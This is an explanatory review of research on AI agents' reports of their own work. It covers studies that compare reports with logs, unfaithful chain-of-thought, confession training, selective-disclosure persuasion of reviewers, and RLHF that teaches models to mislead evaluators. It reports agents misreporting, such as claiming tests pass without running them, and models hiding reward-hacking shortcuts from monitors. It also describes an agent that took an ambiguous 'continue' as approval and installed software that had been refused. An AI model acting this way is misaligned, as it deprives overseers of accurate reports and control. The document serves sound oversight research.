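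## Agents' accounts of their own work: what they leave out

Someone who asks an agent to check its own work still depends on the agent's account of the result, usually a short message listing the files it edited and the tests it ran. A reviewer needs to know whether the account matches what the agent did, gives the agent's real reasons, and includes the facts that would change the reviewer's decision. An accurate account can still leave out the decisive fact, as the agent's paragraph about the invoices did.

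### Comparing reports with logs

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' reports with their actions in 5,851 real programming sessions containing 355,942 tool calls. The sessions come from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' conversations with coding agents, and about 83% of them used Claude Code. A session can leave three records: the plan, which is what the agent said it would do; the log, which is the list of tool calls that the software recorded automatically; and the report, which is the agent's last message to the user.

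To compare English sentences with commands, the researchers turned each plan, log and report into a sequence of actions, each labelled as one of six types, such as reading, writing or executing. A language model picked out the steps in each plan and the claims in each report. The researchers then matched each claim to at most one action in the log.

Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim refers to:

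omission = 1 − (logged actions matched by a claim ÷ all logged actions)

The repair index measures whether the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the log. It uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of steps that appears in both sequences in the same order, with or without other steps in between:

repair = (LCS of report and plan ÷ length of report) − (LCS of report and log ÷ length of report)

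The index runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that the report is closer to the plan.

Suppose the invoice agent plans to read the invoices, run a script that adds them up and write the totals to a file. It reads nine documents, including the vendor's note, but then copies the raw rows into report.csv without running the script. It reports, "I read the invoices, calculated the totals and wrote them to report.csv." The claims about reading and writing match two of the ten actions, so omission is 0.8. All three claims match the plan but only two match the log, so the repair index is 3/3 − 2/3, or about 0.33.

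Suppose the agent instead reports, "I read the invoices and a vendor's note, then copied the raw rows into report.csv." Three of the ten actions match, so omission falls to 0.7. The repair index becomes 2/3 − 3/3, or about −0.33. This second report gives the user a clear reason to refuse, but its omission value is only slightly lower.

### One action in eleven

Across the sessions, reports left out an average of 90.6% of the agent's actions, mentioning about one in eleven. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave each report to a language model and asked it to list the types of action the report implied. The lists had an average F1 score of 0.20, which combines the share of listed types that were correct with the share of actual types that were listed. The two researchers interpret this as a reader recovering about a fifth of the log.

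Both results depend heavily on length. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Each claim can match only one action, so "I updated all twelve files" would count as one, and four claims can cover at most 7% of a 59-action log. Four correct claims would score only 0.13 on F1 against that log. The study also compares only the last message with the log of the whole session, so work that the agent reported in an earlier message can count as omitted.

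Omissions in a report gave little warning of problems with the work. The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where developers later changed or removed the agent's code, and readers recovered no less of the log when the agent had strayed from its plan. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a fuller report means the work went well.

Agents abandoned about 28% of their planned steps on average. The further they departed from the plan, the more closely their report matched the plan rather than the log (rank correlation 0.55). The repair index, which measures this mismatch, had a median of zero and was positive in 38.7% of the 2,327 sessions that had a plan, a log and a report.

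If reports drift this way, they are least reliable when the reviewer most needs to know that something changed. But some of the correlation follows from the formula. When an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so no report can fit the plan better than the log does, and the index can't rise above zero. The more the agent departs from the plan, the higher the index can go. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich showed that the lengths of the three records don't explain the result, but that doesn't remove this problem. They could test for it by pairing each session with a report from a different session and seeing how much of the correlation remains.

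### The check that failed

To find out how often reports were false rather than just incomplete, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to judge whether the log supported the claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle. They then checked 99 of those judgements by hand, without first seeing the model's verdicts.

The human and the model agreed on only 55 of the 99 claims. Cohen's kappa was 0.185, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The model found support for 67% of the claims and the human for 36%, so the model accepted far too many of the agents' claims.

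The model labelled 35.3% of all claims as having no support in the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusions from this figure, although the model's bias toward generous judgments suggests that the true figure is higher. The human's results can't replace it, because the 99 claims were selected from those that the rules couldn't settle. The study therefore can't establish how often agents report things that didn't happen. The omission figure is safer, since a generous judge can only understate what reports leave out.

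In one claim that failed the human check, an agent reported "All tests pass" though it had only searched through the test files in that session. In another, an agent said it had pushed its changes to a shared server, but the log contained no push.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) drew 435 reports at random from the same collection and compared them with the logs by hand. In 162 of them (37%), at least one claim contradicted the log or went beyond what it supported. One researcher labelled the reports and another verified the labels, which is weaker than two people labelling them independently. Some of the claims that went beyond the log may still be true.

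Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims that agents, when challenged by a user, had admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 69% overstated the agent's success. In one case, a user asked an agent to fix errors about missing database tables. The agent added code and said that this "ensures tables exist", but the same errors appeared when the user restarted the server. The new code was discarding every instruction to create a table because each began with a comment. The agent had made the edit it described, so a check that only compared claimed actions with logged ones would have found nothing wrong.

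Sorting out a problem like this took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and about 13 minutes of the agent's time. These averages cover only the errors that users noticed.

### Is leaving things out a fault?

A report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log, which many reviewers don't read. Most actions in a programming session are probably searches and file reads that nobody needs to know about. The materiality test from medical consent is a better guide to what to include than completeness. A report can leave out 58 file reads without misleading anyone, but it would be misleading if it left out the one command that deleted a folder.

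In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data, 1,148 actions (0.3%) looked like irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents or overwriting a project's shared history. They don't report how many of these the agents mentioned. The average omission would be almost the same whether the agents mentioned all of them or none. A count of unreported irreversible actions would be more useful than the average to someone designing an approval screen, and researchers could produce one from the same logs.

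An even better measure would list the facts that would change a sensible reviewer's decision and count how many the report leaves out. The agent's justification for sending report.csv would score badly. Someone has to write the list for each case, however.

Sometimes the important fact is that the agent didn't do something. About a third of the claims in the study described an outcome, such as a fixed bug, rather than an action. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that the screen should mark any such claim if the log contains no action that could have verified it. A reviewer who sees "no test run found" next to "All tests pass" learns that the claim lacks support, which is easy to miss in the report or a quick look at the log.

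### Testing the stated reasons

The log can show that an agent read the vendor's note and then copied the raw rows, but not that it copied them because of the note. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The chain of thought is text the model generates, and it may leave out the factor that decided the answer, even though it looks like a record of how the model reached it.

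Researchers usually test this by planting a hint. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with something in the prompt that points to a different answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint was probably the cause, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought admits it. *CRoS* (2026) scores the result as follows:

acknowledgement rate = switches where the reasoning admits the hint's influence ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

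Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly, and adding a misleading hint makes it change its answer to 40 of them. Its reasoning mentions the hint's effect in 10 of those 40 cases, so the rate is 25%. *CRoS* uses only hints towards wrong answers, and only questions the model gets right without a hint, so that an ordinary mistake is unlikely to look like an effect of the hint.

In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* applied this kind of test to models that reason at length and found that they frequently changed their answers because of a hint their reasoning never mentioned, as *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) recounts. The same year, Emmons and colleagues argued that the problem is limited, because a model that has to write down steps to work out what a hint means can't follow the hint without leaving evidence in its reasoning.

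*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each model got 60 difficult science questions that it could answer correctly at least half the time. A simple hint put a wrong answer in a tag beside the question, while a complex hint gave a rule that the model had to work through to find the suggested answer.

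All eleven models followed simple hints, often without mentioning them. To measure this, Dhoot and colleagues took the share of questions on which a model silently followed the hint and subtracted the share on which it chose the same answer without a hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for the two least affected models to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the difference fell close to zero for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints, but it nearly always disclosed them.

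This is encouraging for anyone who wants to catch complicated misconduct by reading a model's reasoning, but less so for the invoices, because the agent doesn't need to calculate anything to obey a note requesting the raw rows. The explanation is also incomplete, because models tended to mention complex hints even when they could have decoded them silently. Dhoot and colleagues suspect this is a habit from training. If so, models could lose it more easily than if they needed to write out their reasoning to decode the hints. OpenAI has since found that GPT-6 Astra is much better than its predecessor at controlling its visible reasoning, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*.

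Dhoot and colleagues also studied OLMo-3, whose developers have published versions from several stages of its training. After an early stage, the model often worked out the right answer, noted that the hint was different, and openly followed the hint anyway. After the next stage, which trained it to produce preferred answers, it followed hints less often but concealed them more, tending to build an argument for the hinted answer and present it as its own insight. This result comes from one family of models, but the behavior resembles the agent's reassuring paragraph about the auditor.

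A reviewer may see only the final answer, which tends to disclose less than the reasoning. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) examined Qwen3-8B, a small model, and used its internal activity to judge whether a hint had driven the answer. When a hint had done so, the reasoning and answer together acknowledged it in 91–93% of cases, but the answer alone did so in only 24–41%. An approval screen that shows only the agent's conclusion could leave out an acknowledgment that the agent wrote in its reasoning. The reasoning also discussed many hints that seemed to have had no influence, so a mention doesn't prove that a hint affected the answer.

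### When training penalises the admission

Developers can also make a model's reasoning less informative by accident. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes a small training run, not part of Argon or any other production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking also applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without really doing the task, for example by making a program pass a test without fixing the program.

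According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who monitored only the reasoning might have thought that the penalty was working.

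If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46. The model still mentioned most of its shortcuts, but a monitor that relied on those mentions would have missed about four times as many as before.

In a similar run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning as input, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, but two small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a full-sized model. According to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google avoids training directly against the systems that monitor its models' reasoning.

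Other developers have had similar accidents. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function when Anthropic trained Claude Mythos, and that the error also affected two other models. Exposure alone doesn't show that the models learned to hide anything.

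Excluding a model's reasoning from the reward may not be enough to keep it accurate either. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers added a common training penalty that keeps a model close to its original behaviour. The model still learned to take shortcuts, but its reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem.

Mitchell and colleagues argued from incentives alone that briefings can drift towards whatever gets approved, and Google's run shows that something similar can happen in practice. An agent trained on reviewers' approvals could lose reward for admitting a shortcut, and it may find it easier to stop admitting shortcuts than to stop taking them.

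### Confessions

One response is to reward the model separately for admitting what it did. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model has given its answer, a system message asks it for a "confession", which has a fixed structure:

- a list of all the explicit and implicit instructions, constraints and objectives that the answer should have satisfied
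- an assessment of whether the answer satisfied each one
- any uncertainties, ambiguities or difficult judgement calls

During training, a separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. That score never affects the reward for the main answer, so the model is not penalized for admitting that it cheated. The OpenAI researchers compare this to an "anonymous tip line" where someone can collect a reward for turning themselves in and still keep the proceeds (quoted in Willison, 2026).

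In one example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model writes "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence. These counts are wrong but might fool a careless grader. In the confession, the model lists the alternating lengths as an objective it failed to meet.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. OpenAI's wording suggests this is a share of all cases, not of violations. If the model had broken instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations. A company that wants to rely on confessions needs to know the percentage of violations that go unconfessed, because a reviewer would not hear about them.

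OpenAI also trained the model with a weak grader that it could fool. The model learned to exploit the grader in its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and by the end of training it confessed to nearly all of its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth with evidence is usually easier than inventing a consistent story that will convince the grader. This is plausible for a word count, but it might not hold for a more capable model on a long and complicated task, where the grader can't easily check the story. OpenAI describes the work as a small proof of concept.

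According to OpenAI, most missed confessions happened because the model was confused and didn't recognise its mistake. In the invoice case, a confession would have to list "summary totals only" among the instructions and check the file against that instruction, which might be enough to reveal that the file contains raw rows. But if the prompt injection has confused the agent into accepting the vendor's note as part of its task, the agent could list the note's request as another objective and report that it met both.

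Confessions only work as intended if nobody punishes the model for them in training. If a reviewer reads a confession and sensibly refuses the action, and the developer then counts that refusal against the agent, the agent again has a reason not to confess.

*Split Personality Training* (February 2026) puts the honest reporter in a removable set of extra weights that are switched off while the main model works. The paper points out that training the reporter therefore can't make the main model worse at its job. Developers can train the reporter to flag problems as readily as they like, although too many false alarms would still lower the legitimate approval rate.

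### Records the agent doesn't write

A log kept by separate software, like the one behind Hossain and colleagues' ledger, doesn't depend on whether the agent has understood its mistake. But it covers only what passes through that software, and it doesn't explain why the agent acted. An agent's confession can point to a broken instruction or a doubtful judgement that a reviewer would take a long time to find in the log.

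An agent's confession and the log are more useful together. If the agent confesses that it included raw rows, the reviewer can confirm this in the file, and someone can still check the log for what the agent missed if it confesses nothing.

Software can do some of that comparison. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the log and returns the evidence for its verdict. It scored 93% on 419 of their hand-labelled reports, measured by macro-F1, which weights faithful and unfaithful reports equally. The same model scored about 13 points lower when they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. Checkers therefore seem to benefit from specific guidance, such as an instruction to look for claims of success that go beyond what the agent tested.

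This result is much better than that of Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's automatic judge, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model. The tasks differed, so a stronger model may not account for the whole improvement. Yang and colleagues also developed and tested their detector on conversations from the same collection, and it might do worse on an agent that handles invoices or email. A company could find out by labelling a few hundred of its own agents' reports by hand, as Yang and colleagues did, before showing the detector's verdict next to the approval button.

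## Persuasion by true but selected information

A tool that compares each claim in a report with the log would pass the agent's paragraph about the supplier invoices, because nothing in it is false. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) proves that selected information can still sway a reviewer who remembers that the agent is seeking approval and perfectly discounts what it says.

### A reviewer who reasons perfectly

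"Bayesian Persuasion" (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as often as possible. The prosecutor must report the results of an investigation honestly but decides what to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. An agent is in a similar position if it must report its checks truthfully but chooses which checks to run.

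Suppose 30% of the actions an agent proposes are safe, and the reviewer approves an action if it is at least 50% likely to be safe. The agent gains from every approval, whether or not the action is safe. If the agent reports nothing, the reviewer refuses everything, because each action is probably unsafe. If it reports everything, the reviewer approves the 30% that are safe.

The agent can do better by fixing a rule in advance. It runs a check that every safe action passes, along with three in seven of the unsafe ones, and it always reports the true result. For 100 proposed actions, the reports look like this:

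| | "Passed the check" | "Failed the check" |
|---|---|---|
| Safe actions (30) | 30 | 0 |
| Unsafe actions (70) | 30 | 40 |

The reviewer knows the rule and the agent's motive. When a report says "passed", they calculate the chance that the action is safe:

P(safe | passed) = (0.3 × 1) ÷ (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5

This just meets the reviewer's standard, so they approve. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent reviewer approves, but a check that passed very slightly fewer unsafe actions would remove the indifference.) When the reported result is "failed", the action is certainly unsafe and the reviewer refuses. The reviewer therefore approves 60 actions out of 100, twice as many as with full information. The unsafe approval rate is 43%, though nobody has lied or made a mistake in reasoning.

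The check helps the agent because it is conclusive only about actions the reviewer would have refused anyway. The agent loses no approvals by admitting that 40 actions are unsafe, and the admission makes the other 60 look just good enough to approve.

These reports make the reviewer no more accurate than someone who refuses all 100 actions without reading anything. That person would be right 70 times. With the reports, the reviewer is also right 70 times, on 30 safe actions and 40 unsafe ones.

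"The recipient is on the approved list" could serve as a check of this kind. Every legitimate message to the auditor passes it, and so does report.csv with the raw rows inside. A developer who kept whichever checks led to the most approvals could arrive at the same rule by trial and error, without the agent planning it.

### When most requests are safe

In practice, probably far more than 30% of requests are safe, which changes the agent's best strategy. If 99% are safe and the reviewer's standard is still 50%, the reviewer approves by default, so the agent gains nothing by adding information to a one-line prompt.

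Selection pays off when the reviewer would otherwise refuse, which is more likely when a mistake would be very costly. If p is the share of actions that are safe and t is the probability of safety that the reviewer requires, the largest share of unsafe actions that the agent can get approved along with all the safe ones is

[p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − t) ÷ t]

If 30% of actions are safe (p = 0.3) and the reviewer approves any action that seems at least 50% likely to be safe (t = 0.5), an AI that selects which true information to show can get up to three in seven unsafe actions approved. If 99% of actions are safe but the reviewer wants to be 99.9% sure, that share falls to about 10%, and at a standard of 99.99% it falls to about 1%. Strict reviewers are therefore harder to exploit. Robertson reached a similar conclusion for a judge who especially dislikes convicting the innocent.

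### The commitment assumption

The result depends on the agent committing to its rule before it knows how a particular action will turn out. The agent also can't hide or alter the check's outcome afterwards, and the reviewer has to know the rule. Without commitment, an agent whose action had just failed the check would gain by reporting a pass. If it could do so, a reported pass would carry no information, and the reviewer would go back to refusing everything.

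Kamenica and Gentzkow admit that this assumption is strong, but argue that it often roughly holds. American prosecutors, for example, have a constitutional duty to disclose material evidence that favours the accused. The assumption also fits software fairly well, because a developer sets up a model and its checks once, and the same rule then applies to thousands of requests.

The assumption that the reviewer knows the rule is less realistic, because approval screens don't show what share of unsafe actions would pass the same checks. A reviewer who takes "passed" as proof of safety would keep approving even if the check passed every action. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other way of communicating would gain the sender more, so 60% is the most the agent can achieve in this example, provided the reviewer reasons correctly about what they read.

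### When silence gives the agent away

An older result is more reassuring. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied a sender who already knows the facts and can prove them, and who may omit some but can't lie. They found that, under certain conditions, omitting facts doesn't help the sender.

Suppose report.csv could contain one of four things, all equally likely: totals only, totals with supplier names, raw invoice rows, or raw rows with bank details. The reviewer scores these 3, 2, 1 and 0 for acceptability, and the agent's goal is to get the highest possible score for the file. The agent can prove what the file contains by opening it on screen.

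If the agent shows nothing, the reviewer might first assume an average file, with a score of 1.5. An agent with either of the two best files would then do better by showing it. Once the reviewer realises this, they can conclude that a hidden file is one of the two worst, which have an average score of 0.5. An agent whose file contains raw rows without bank details would then also rather show it. Only the agent with the worst file shows nothing, so the reviewer knows that a hidden file is the worst one.

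Economists call this unraveling. For a yes-or-no decision, it suggests that the reviewer should refuse any request to send a file unless the agent shows what is in it, since an agent with a harmless file can easily do so.

But the argument holds only if the reviewer knows what is missing. Milgrom's *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) describes a salesman who uses a chart of projected lifetime costs to promote one model of furnace. A buyer who notices that the chart leaves out repairs can ask about them. The reviewer in the invoice case doesn't know that a vendor's note gave the agent instructions, so they can't infer anything from its absence from the briefing.

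The reviewer also has to be confident that the agent has the information. If the agent might not know what is in the file, its silence could be innocent. An agent can also avoid knowing something by not checking. Kamenica (2019) explains that a sender who publicly chooses how much to learn, and then discloses only what it likes in verifiable messages, gets the same result as the prosecutor. A duty to tell the truth would therefore not reduce the 60% if the agent could still choose its own checks.

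A short briefing has to omit most of what the agent did, so a missing fact is suspicious only if such briefings normally include it. The agent also can't prove some facts, such as the auditor's discretion.

Even when all the conditions hold, people may not be suspicious enough. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory in a simple game in which one player could disclose private information to another. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what the senders hadn't told them, unless they got repeated feedback, which someone who reviews approval requests may never receive. The senders predicted the receivers' behaviour accurately on average, and those predictions were closely related to how much they withheld.

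### Longer explanations

Unlike the reviewer in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, who responds only to information, real people also respond to how much text there is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 301 people in the United States. Each person saw 40 questions with an AI's answers and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The questions were either trivia or multiple-choice questions from high-school to professional level, and the models answered 50% to 63% of them correctly.

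In the main comparison, 179 participants saw explanations that varied in length and in how sure the AI said it was. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones had a median of 24 to 34. The shortest version gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]."

Steyvers and colleagues found that people were more confident in the AI's answers when the explanations were longer. The data were 25 times as likely if long explanations raised confidence more than short ones as if length made no difference (a Bayes factor of 25). The evidence that short explanations raised confidence more than a bare sentence was stronger, with a Bayes factor above 100.

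The researchers then asked whether the extra text helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. They used a measure called AUC:

AUC = the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one

A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare sentence, and the Bayes factor moderately favoured no difference. The long explanations made people more confident but no better at judging the answers.

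Most participants didn't know enough to check the multiple-choice answers, and the researchers told those with trivia questions not to look anything up. The result therefore applies best to text the reader can't check, like most of the agent's paragraph about the auditor.

The experiment also suggests that accurately stated confidence is more useful than length. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only about 0.6, so the explanations left out much of the information in those probabilities. When Steyvers and colleagues selected the responses in which the stated confidence matched the internal probability, people's AUC improved. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't, probably because they had no better answer to switch to. A reviewer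 can refuse or look more closely, so "I have not checked whether the file contains only totals" might help them more than another hundred words about the ledger.

### Many facts on one side

Experiments on political persuasion have been much larger. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model, and rated it again. In the treatment groups, the researchers told the model to argue for a particular position. They measured the effect as the difference in final opinion between these groups and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

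Each model received one of eight instructions at random. Conversations moved opinions by an average of 8.34 points when the model was simply told to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.60 points when it was told to concentrate on facts and evidence, the largest effect of the eight. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point.

The number of checkable claims seems to explain much of this. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion, and differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the experimental conditions. The researchers randomised the instructions, not the claims, so the claims may not have caused all of the added persuasion. Across the instructions, the correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76, but this estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99.

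Hackenburg and colleagues also had an AI fact-checker rate 466,769 claims, after comparing a sample of its ratings with those of professionals. It rated 81% as accurate. The most persuasive models and instructions tended to produce less accurate claims. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the one from August 2024, but its accuracy was 12.5 points lower. But among open models that the researchers had trained in the same way, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

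The evidence suggests that the false claims weren't what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims and was no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, false claims weren't associated with more persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts and fewer than 10 under the other instructions, so it also made about twice as many true claims. The false claims look like a by-product of trying to make so many claims.

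Fact-checking approval requests might therefore leave most of the problem in place, because an agent could replace each false statement with a true one that favours approval, and the briefing might be just as persuasive.

### Political opinions and approvals

Political opinions differ from approvals in several ways, some of which could make the effect on approvals larger and others smaller. A ten-point shift on an agreement scale does not imply a ten-point change in the unsafe approval rate. A small shift in opinion won't change the decision of a reviewer who is already sure, but it can determine the decision of one who is undecided. In the prosecutor model, the reviewer is always undecided when they approve.

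Reviewers usually read a message rather than have a nine-minute conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested 200-word written messages. The conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive, which implies that the messages moved opinions by about 7 points. That figure is a better guide to the effect of a written briefing, although the conversation results are still relevant for agents that reviewers can question.

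Most people already have views on taxes or immigration, which may limit how much anyone can change their minds. A reviewer could be easier to persuade, because few people have views on whether a particular file should go to an auditor. Unlike the participants, though, reviewers can check many of the agent's claims against the file and the log. Whether they do depends on how long checking takes.

Perhaps the greatest difference is that the researchers told the models to persuade, while an agent that reconciles invoices has no such instruction. The experiments show how persuasive a model can be when told to persuade, but not how often an agent would try to, or how strongly it would drift toward persuasion without trying. The study's newest models also date from early 2025, and today's could well be more persuasive.

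### Training on human approval

Training that rewards approval can favour persuasive briefings without anyone intending it, as Mitchell and colleagues argue. Roughly, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method, people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the first model to score well on those predictions.

The best-known experiment on this is by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models on two tasks, which were answering a question about a long story and arguing for the answer, and writing a program. The story task used two versions of the reward, one specific to the task and one based on people's general preferences between chatbots. The programming task rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, as a stand-in for human judgement.

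The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers about the stories, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program.

| | Evaluators' error rate before training | After | Wrong outputs approved before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
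| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved, which is an unsafe approval rate, rose by 18 to 24 points. The models barely improved at the tasks. After training, they defended wrong answers more consistently, with quotations selectively picked from the story or invented. Their faulty programs were harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests more often. The evaluators spent about as long on the outputs as before, so they had not become lazy.

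These results were widely cited as evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, later examined the code and found that the training was far from ordinary. The program cut each story off so early that the model being trained lacked the information to answer 86–88% of the questions. The reward model never saw the story, so it couldn't reward answers for being correct. As a result, the model being trained could only learn to sound convincing.

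Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward, using a newer model, full stories and some other corrections. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they no longer saw the sign of cheating they had been looking for, which was rewards rising while accuracy fell. They didn't see it with the newer model and shortened stories either, though accuracy hardly improved. They didn't rerun the other two versions or repeat the human evaluation. The programming task also had shortened inputs, but they would be somewhat surprised if these explained most of the effect there.

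The original researchers replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that shortened inputs are common when computing power is limited. They had withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to read long documents.

The critics have the stronger argument about ordinary training, because the experiment can't show how much a well-designed training process would teach a model to mislead. But the flawed version is uncomfortably similar to an approval request. A reviewer who approves "Send report.csv to the auditor?" hasn't seen the file, so a developer who trains the agent on that approval is rewarding it for sending a file that nobody checked. The forum post *When Your AIs Deceive You*, on training with evaluators who see only part of what happened, discusses a similar case. A model gives the answer a user wants and secretly changes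 a file to make it look true, and the reward it gets encourages it to do so again.

Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on feedback has led to misleading behaviour in real products. That feedback came from users rather than paid evaluators, and a click on an approval button is much more like user feedback.

### An ambiguous "continue"

Persuasion can also shape what counts as an approval. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes an incident in a university lab that used several agents. One agent recommended installing a software tool immediately. A second agent, responsible for oversight, objected, and the head of the lab decided against the installation. The first agent acknowledged an instruction to stand down.

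Six hours later, the head of the lab sent the agent a social media thread about the same tool to discuss and asked if it had any insights. The agent correctly described a problem with the lab's configuration and then presented the tool as the solution, turning its analysis into advocacy. The head of the lab replied "continué", which they normally used to mean "keep talking". The agent wrote "with your approval, I will proceed to install" and started at once. It installed 107 components, overwrote a registry, and within twelve minutes tried to run a command with administrator rights. The head of the lab then told it to stop.

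This is a single case, and the agent had unusually wide permissions and conflicting instructions, so it can't show that the thread caused the behaviour. Cuadros and Maiga conclude that an ambiguous remark should never authorise a consequential action, and that software should enforce an earlier refusal instead of relying on the agent to remember it. A proper approval request would have helped too, particularly if it had included the words "You decided against this six hours ago", a fact the agent left out of its account of the tool's benefits.

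### Telling informing from persuading

It is hard to distinguish informing a reviewer from persuading them. Accuracy is not a sufficient test, because a true briefing can still be thoroughly one-sided. Intent is also unreliable, since an agent may have none in the ordinary sense, and Spence and McLellan both meant well when they kept quiet about a risk. There is no neutral selection of facts to compare a briefing against, because any briefing short enough to read has to leave most things out and put something first.

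Testing how a briefing affects people's decisions is easier, and Steyvers and colleagues' measure of discrimination is one way to do it. A briefing has informed reviewers if it makes them more willing to approve good requests and less willing to approve bad ones, but has only persuaded them if it makes them more willing to approve both. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) proposes a related measure that compares people's trust in correct and misleading explanations. In its study of more than 200 people, trust in wrong answers stayed close to trust in right ones.

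The prosecutor model shows why it isn't enough to judge a briefing by how well the reviewer discriminates between safe and unsafe actions. With the agent's reports, the reviewer approves 100% of safe actions and 43% of unsafe ones. This 57-point gap is wider than the gap for three of the four screens in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, so the agent's reporting rule would look like a good briefing. The reports are informative, but they give the reviewer only as much information as the agent needs to get approval.

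A second test is whether the reviewer decides better with the briefing than without it, given how much they mind each kind of mistake. The agent's rule fails this test because the reviewer is right 70 times out of 100 either way.

A company could also give an expert plenty of time with the complete records of a sample of past decisions, and count how many the expert would reverse. If nearly all the reversals turn approvals into refusals, the briefings may have been tilted towards approval. In the prosecutor model, all 30 mistakes are of this kind. But reviewers who are used to harmless requests approve too much even with a neutral briefing, so the company would need to give other reviewers the same requests, with briefings of the same length that the agent didn't write, and see whether the imbalance shrinks.

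Like the approval rates, all these tests require someone to judge which requests were bad. That is hard when an agent asks to book the more expensive of two hotels and describes the view. The user may approve, enjoy the stay and never regret it, and there may be no fact about whether the agent revealed a preference the user already had or created a new one.

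## Deliberately telling the overseer less: the low-bandwidth proposal

An agent can persuade a reviewer only with text the reviewer sees. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed limiting a human overseer to messages too small to mislead or corrupt the reader. The idea comes from research on how people could supervise AI systems that are better than they are at the task, not from work on approval screens.

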